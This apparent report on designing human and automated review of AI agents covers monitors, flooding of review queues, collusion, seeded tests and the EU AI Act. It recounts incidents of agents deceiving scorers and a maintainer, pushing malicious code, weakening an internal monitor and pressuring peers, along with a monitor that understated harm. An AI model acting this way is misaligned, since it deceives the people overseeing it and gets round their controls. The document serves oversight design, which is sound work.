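The incident therefore provides little evidence of agents targeting human reviewers. It is more worrying for monitors, because the scorer the agents imagined would have worked much like one, reading a record of their actions and deciding whether they had behaved properly. A record that an agent falsified to deceive a scorer would also mislead a person who relied on it.

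None of the agents alerted a human. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only three to six that considered reporting it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. A few agents showed restraint. One declined to take part in the attack. Another asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

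### The nearest cases to flooding and collusion

On 4 July, the agents at OpenAI overloaded the package system through heavy use, causing an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. Nothing suggests that the agents intended this, and the overload affected a server rather than a team of reviewers. OpenAI switched to a new copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages, but within days other agents had started communicating in the same way.

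These incidents are a poor test of whether agents would flood an audit queue, because the agents may not have faced one. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its evaluation as it ran. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

Afterwards, there was too much material for humans to review in full. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

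Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the change sent to Hugging Face did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive, so a person who read only that summary would have thought the change much less serious than it was. The investigators saw no specific evidence that Sol did this on purpose, but they could not rule out that it had lied elsewhere.

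Of these cases, this one comes closest to a colluding monitor, but it is weak evidence of collusion. Sol also made mistakes that helped nobody, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart. It was probably not covering for a copy of itself, since most of the agents ran on a different model. The case is better evidence that an honest monitor can understate harm.

The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's agents also weakened an internal monitoring system, but this was interference with monitoring rather than a monitor withholding flags. So far, researchers have deliberately created all the known examples of colluding monitors.

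### Persistence, imitation or opposition to oversight

AISI says the agent acted as it did to complete the task. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly told Scientific American that AI systems have long found shortcuts that achieve a goal while defeating its purpose, and that an AI system asked to hack will hack. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

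Persistence at a task fits the evidence well. At OpenAI, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Persistence also explains whom the agents tried to deceive. The OpenAI agents believed that a scorer decided whether they succeeded, and they paid little attention to people. In AISI's test, the agent's plan depended on a maintainer's approval, so it tried to deceive the maintainer.

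If persistence is the right explanation, companies still have reason to worry. When an agent needs a person's approval to finish its work, the reviewer is one of the obstacles between the agent and its goal, so the agent could try to manipulate the reviewer without having any aim beyond the task. Two incidents are not enough to establish this pattern, and both involved agents assigned to break into computer systems. An agent asked to tidy up a database may be much less inclined to use deception.

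Imitation may explain the form the behaviour took. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of fraud, accounts of hacking and quarrels between software developers. A false endorsement from an invented colleague is an old trick, and the attack on Shambaugh resembles many human complaints about a rejected contribution. But imitation does not explain well why an agent would use a particular trick at a particular moment. A difficult task could give an agent a reason to use a trick it learned from human writing, so the two explanations are compatible.

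A persistent aim to defeat oversight would be more dangerous. We would expect an agent with that aim to hide from its overseers in many kinds of task, even when hiding did not help with the task. The OpenAI transcripts contain little of this behavior. OpenAI's researchers also told the investigators that a dedicated search for severe deception, which was still under way, had found nothing notable. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so the reasoning is more useful as evidence of their motives, though it may not reveal all of them.

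Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, nonetheless thinks the incidents should be taken extremely seriously. He infers that the behaviour is hard to get rid of, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He is arguing that agents persistently take unauthorised routes, not that they oppose oversight as such.

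One finding from OpenAI makes collusion between copies of a model more plausible. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for others, and a few did so after other agents pressed them. Many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances of success, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One researcher also pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations. Even so, an agent that will give up its own score to help its peers might also withhold a flag when monitoring them.

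Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope METR and OpenAI agreed for the Hugging Face investigation covered neither question. Persistence is the best-supported explanation for now, mainly because it accounts for the choice of targets without assuming an aim that nobody has observed.

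### Why a successful case might leave no record

All three incidents became known because something failed or attracted attention. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of its infrastructure. The attack on Shambaugh was public from the start. If the maintainer in AISI's case had accepted the malicious code and nobody had noticed the network traffic, the project's history would have shown a routine bug fix with a favourable review.

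Successful manipulation of an audit queue could look ordinary. If an agent persuades a reviewer, the record shows an approved action with a good reason attached. If the agent floods the queue, the harmful action is one of many flagged actions that nobody had time to open. If a monitor colludes with the agent, the record shows only a case that the monitor marked as harmless.

A record of failed attempts to manipulate review is weak evidence that most attempts fail, because successful attempts may be harder to discover. Suppose agents make 100 attempts and half succeed. If organisations discover half of the failed attempts but only 5% of the successful ones, they will know of 25 failures and two or three successes. About 90% of the known attempts will be failures, although only half of all attempts failed.

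Agents may also damage the evidence. The falsified steps in the OpenAI transcripts were obvious, but the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed more sophisticated ones. iTnews reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests for behaviour like Mythos 5's. Such a scan can find only behaviour that the transcripts preserve and the scanning software recognises.

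The lack of known cases is some evidence that flooding and collusion are rare. The evidence is stronger for flooding, because a flood large enough to work is conspicuous. If agents often flooded review queues, some organisation would probably have traced a burst of false alarms to an agent that was doing harm at the same time. Collusion is harder to notice, so it could easily be fairly common without any known cases.

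## Designing and testing a review process that resists manipulation

An organisation can secure its review process as it would a computer system, by listing what an attacker could damage and deciding how to protect each item. Ditz and colleagues drew up such a list for human oversight of AI in general, combining three standard goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) with four conditions that earlier research had identified for effective oversight. The table applies their list to an audit queue.

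| What to protect | What it means for an audit queue |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Agents cannot read reviewers' passwords, notes or test cases |
| Integrity | The records that reviewers read are complete and unaltered |
| Availability | Reviewers and their tools can keep working when the queue is long |
| Epistemic access | Reviewers see enough evidence to understand what an agent did |
| Causal power | Reviewers can stop an agent, and the agent cannot overrule them |
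| Self-control | Reviewers are rested and free from threats |
| Fitting intentions | Reviewers want to find harm and gain nothing by overlooking it |

Ditz and colleagues count AI agents among the possible attackers, so agents need fewer privileges than the people who oversee them. In particular, no agent should have access to a reviewer's account or be able to edit the logs that reviewers read.

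Ordinary security measures do little against flooding or persuasion, because an agent that raises false alarms or writes a misleading justification is using channels the organisation gave it. Flooding threatens availability and persuasion threatens epistemic access, and protecting both depends mostly on how the organisation runs its reviews. Ditz and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise manipulation, but their analysis is theoretical, and they don't measure how well any of their countermeasures work.

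### When the queue is full

Reviewers in the worked example leave 809 of the day's 1,009 flags unopened. If the system fails open, it lets those 809 actions proceed, including about seven harmful ones. If it fails closed, it holds them all, including about 802 harmless ones.

The organisation could instead hold only actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, messages to outsiders and the deletion of the last copy of a file. Suppose its agents take 50 such actions a day, and one of them is harmful every other day. Reviewers approve or refuse all 50 in advance, whether or not the monitor flagged them, and have 150 reviews left for other flags. Alternatively, the organisation could slow every agent until the monitor raises only 200 flags a day.

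The table compares these rules, assuming for now that reviewers recognise every harmful action they open.

| Rule | Effect on the agents' work | Harmful actions that go ahead per day | Irreversible ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Almost none | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Hold only irreversible actions | 50 actions wait for approval | 8.2 | 0 |
| Hold every flagged action | The backlog grows by 809 actions a day | 1 | 0.05 |
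| Slow all agents to the pace of review | Output falls to about 20% | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Holding only irreversible actions stops no more harmful actions than failing open does, but the organisation can still undo the ones that go ahead. It also still works if the monitor withholds flags, because the list of irreversible actions doesn't depend on the monitor.

Holding every flagged action can greatly reduce agents' output even though the monitor flags only 1% of actions, because an agent often cannot continue without the action it is waiting for. Each of the fifty agents receives about 20 flags a day, and reviewers can clear four of those. If every held action stops the agent, its output falls to about a fifth. Deliberately slowing the agents would reduce output by the same amount but avoid a growing pile of half-finished tasks.

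Both rules also give a saboteur another way to cause harm. An agent could trigger many false alarms to delay the other agents' work, which can be damaging if one of the held actions repairs a security flaw. The organisation can limit this by reserving four reviews a day for each agent, so that an agent with many flags mainly delays its own work. Reserving reviews complements a cap on each agent's flags, though it also slows honest agents whose work triggers many alarms.

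For most organisations, it seems best to start by holding irreversible actions and letting other unreviewed actions proceed. A second automated stage would normally reduce the queue to 108 cases, making it practical to hold all flagged actions except on unusually busy days.

Deciding which actions are reversible is harder than it sounds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems of several AI agents. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. An AI model annotated the runs, most of which were failed attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions are only a rough guide to harmful actions.

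Restoring an agent to an earlier state also does not undo its effects on other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a coworker at a simulated company. It renamed its own chat account after that coworker, sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back. The organisation should therefore classify actions by what they change outside the agent, and should not let the agent classify them.

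Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If a company keeps deleted files for seven days, somebody has to check the flagged deletions within that time. A reviewer's refusal should also start a repair as well as stop the agent, because noticing a problem doesn't fix it. In 31% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent, tool or checker flagged something wrong, but no response removed the error.

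### Seeded test cases and the airport example

Airports have long used seeded test cases to measure how much their security staff miss. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports do this to about 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener raises an alarm, the software immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

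Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from lucky ones. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the first two and a half years, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8. Reaching that level took an average of 214 tests over the whole study.

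The researchers also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the projected images. But screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, with the odds of catching a real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their projected-image score. Seeded tests can therefore show who needs help and whether performance is changing, but they probably overstate how much real harm reviewers catch.

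### What 60 catches out of 100 can show

Suppose an organisation places 100 seeded test cases in its queue and reviewers stop 60 of them. The estimated catch rate, *h*, is 60%. With *n* independent tests, its standard error is:

√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 4.9 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving its width would take 400 tests.

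If reviewers caught 50 out of 100 the following month, the drop could easily be due to chance, because the difference between two such results has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. Results for individual reviewers are even less certain. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true rate from about 40% to 80%. Even a perfect score on 30 tests is consistent with a true catch rate of about 90%.

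The calculation also assumes that each test gives separate information. If the 100 tests consist of ten copies each of ten kinds of harm, and reviewers either recognise a kind or don't, the organisation has effectively run only ten tests. The interval then widens to roughly 30% to 90%, so adding new kinds of harm improves the estimate more than adding copies of the same ones.

Tests that place items directly in the queue measure only the reviewers. A full test would have an agent attempt a harmless imitation of a harmful action in an isolated environment, so that the monitors have to notice it too. In the two-stage example, the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the second model keeps 90% of those, and reviewers might catch 60% of what reaches them, so the whole process would stop only about 49%. Covert tests at airports similarly cover bag searches and pat-downs, which projected images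 don't test, and Buser and colleagues advise against replacing the covert tests.

### When people or models recognise the test

Tests lose much of their value if reviewers can tell them apart from real cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of dangerous items, according to the study.

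Reviewers could recognize a seeded command in a similar way, for example because it names a server that doesn't exist. They can also come to recognize test items through familiarity. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had got used to the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. As scores rose, the tests also became worse at distinguishing between screeners, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

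An AI monitor might also recognise a test and flag it, while missing or withholding flags on real harm. When testing people, the organisation can avoid this by changing only the text that reviewers see, as Anthropic did in its experiment. To test a monitor, the organisation needs cases that the monitor reads, preferably based on records of real incidents. It can then compare the monitor's score with what back-checks find. A monitor that does very well on tests but often clears harmful actions needs investigating.

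### Whether tests make reviewers more alert

Tests take time, but they make harmful-looking cases more common, which should make reviewers more willing to refuse. If ten of the day's 200 cases are tests, the share that look harmful rises from about 1% to about 6%.

The signal detection formulas indicate how large the effect could be. A reviewer with an ability of 2 who treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a mistaken refusal catches 56% of harmful actions in the original queue. If the reviewer adjusted fully to the higher rate and treated missed tests as seriously as missed harm, the catch rate would rise to 87%. Mistaken refusals would also rise, from about six a day to 35, because the tests would make reviewers more suspicious without improving their ability to recognise harm.

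Real reviewers would probably adjust only partly. Airports use projected images partly to keep screeners alert and motivated, but the studies described here were not designed to measure that benefit. Telling reviewers immediately that an alarm was not a test also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software says it contains no projected image. Occasional covert tests remind them that such a bag can still contain a threat.

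The organisation needs to track mistaken refusals as well as the catch rate, because reviewers could pass every test by refusing everything. It can count mistaken refusals in ordinary cases, since about 99% of these are harmless and an investigation after each refusal shows whether it was justified.

### Hours, pace and authority

EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening at airports to 20 minutes, after which screeners must take a break or do other work. The evidence for this particular limit is mixed. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes airport data in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell increasingly fast. But in a laboratory experiment reported by Buser, screeners who worked for an hour without a break did as well as those who rested for ten minutes after every 20. In her four-month field study, detection fell over time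 only when screeners had to examine many images per minute. She suggests that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes could be acceptable.

These results suggest limiting the pace of review in an audit queue as well as its duration. When more flags arrive, the organisation should bring in more people or apply its rule for a full queue, not shorten the time for each case. Anthropic's testers had become much less careful after 50 prompts, which is a reason to keep shifts below 50 cases. The worked example does this with 40 cases a day. However, the testers were answering quick prompts, and reviewers who spend six minutes on a case may tire at a different rate.

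Managers shouldn't judge reviewers by how many cases they close, because approving is usually faster than refusing. Seeded tests are a better measure, but it takes time to collect enough results to judge an individual fairly. If five reviewers shared ten tests a day, each would need about 107 working days, or five months, to complete the 214 tests that gave a reliability of 0.8 at the airport. Until then, the results are more suitable for training than for rewards or penalties.

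Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent without asing its owner and without being punished if they are mistaken. Reviewers who are as cautious as the organisation wants will refuse several harmless actions for each harmful one they stop, and a manager who criticises each of these refusals will teach them to approve more. Managers may still need the power to restart an agent, but they should have to record why. Ditz and colleagues also recommend a secure channel through which reviewers can report threats and undue pressure.

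### Two reviewers on the same case

Two reviewers who judge each action separately should miss fewer harmful actions than one reviewer would. If each catches 60% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will catch a harmful action 84% of the time. This falls to 72% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

When an action needs approval from two reviewers, they must decide without seeing each other's answers, since the second might otherwise defer to the first. It would also help if one of them didn't read the agent's justification, because a misleading account could deceive both. Requiring two approvals makes it harder to get a harmful action through by threatening or bribing one reviewer, but mistaken refusals nearly double if either reviewer can refuse an action.

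Double review takes time away from other cases. If reviewers choose flags at random, reading 200 once stops about 1.1 harmful actions a day, whereas reading 100 twice stops about 0.75. A first reading finds a share *h* of harmful actions, and an independent second reading finds a further *h*(1 − *h*). Reading a case a second time is therefore better than opening a new one only if the first case's expected harm (the chance that it is harmful multiplied by the damage) is more than 1/(1 − *h*) times the new case's. With a 60% catch rate, that threshold is 2.5 times, rising to five times if the results of the two readings have a correlation of 0.5.

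### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these principles into legal duties for high-risk systems. *Article 14*, as reproduced in amended form by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

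The Act requires double review in one area, remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the system's user acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

These duties cover much of what Ditz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but not the capacity of the review team. Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer, requires no measured catch rate and doesn't specify what happens to cases that nobody has time to open. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the duty to enable awareness of the bias hard to enforce. The organisation using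 a system usually decides how long the queue and the shifts are, and a reviewer who understands automation bias can still lack the time to check cases.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III duties were originally due in August 2026 and cover AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only edits a company's own software would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act may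 set no minimum standard for many of the audit queues discussed here.

### One day's 200 reviews

The organisation in the worked example could divide its daily reviews as follows:

- 50 reviews go to the irreversible actions that need approval.
- 70 go to the flags with the highest danger scores.
- 40 go to flags chosen at random from the rest.
- 30 go to back-checks. An independent model rereads a random 3% of the actions that the monitor cleared and passes on about 30 that look suspicious.
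- 10 go to seeded test cases.

The table shows how many of the day's ten harmful actions reviewers would find in three situations. It assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions they open, that the independent model recognises 60% of those it rereads, and that danger scores follow the bell curves described earlier.

| Use of reviews | Harm is accidental | Harmful actions all get low scores | Monitor withholds every real flag |
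|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions (50) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Highest-ranked flags (70) | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random flags (40) | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Back-checks (30) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Seeded tests (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When harm is accidental, reviewers find nearly all of the harmful actions they catch among the highest-ranked flags. Moving the 80 reviews spent on random flags, back-checks and tests to the highest-ranked flags would catch only about 0.4 more harmful actions a day, because most of the real flags are already near the top. Missing those actions is the tradeoff for protection against the other two situations. The number would differ with a real monitor, whose scores may not follow such simple curves.

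The 40 random reviews take four hours of reviewers' time a day and find almost nothing unless an agent has learned which actions get low scores. In that case, they would catch about one of its harmful actions a week, which could be enough to expose every other agent running on the same model.

The 30 back-checks take three hours. If the monitor withheld every real flag, the checks would have about a 90% chance of exposing at least one case within 22 working days.

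The ten seeded tests take an hour and stop no harm directly, but over a month of 21 working days they provide 210 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. Every other number in the table depends on that rate. If it were 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the day's reviews would find about 0.9 accidental harms instead of 4.1.

If the organisation had capacity for another 70 reviews, it should probably use them for second readings of the highest-ranked flags. About 9% of those flags are real, compared with about 1% of the next 70 in the ranking. Reviewers would find about 1.5 more harmful actions a day through independent second readings, compared with about 0.4 by opening the next 70 flags.
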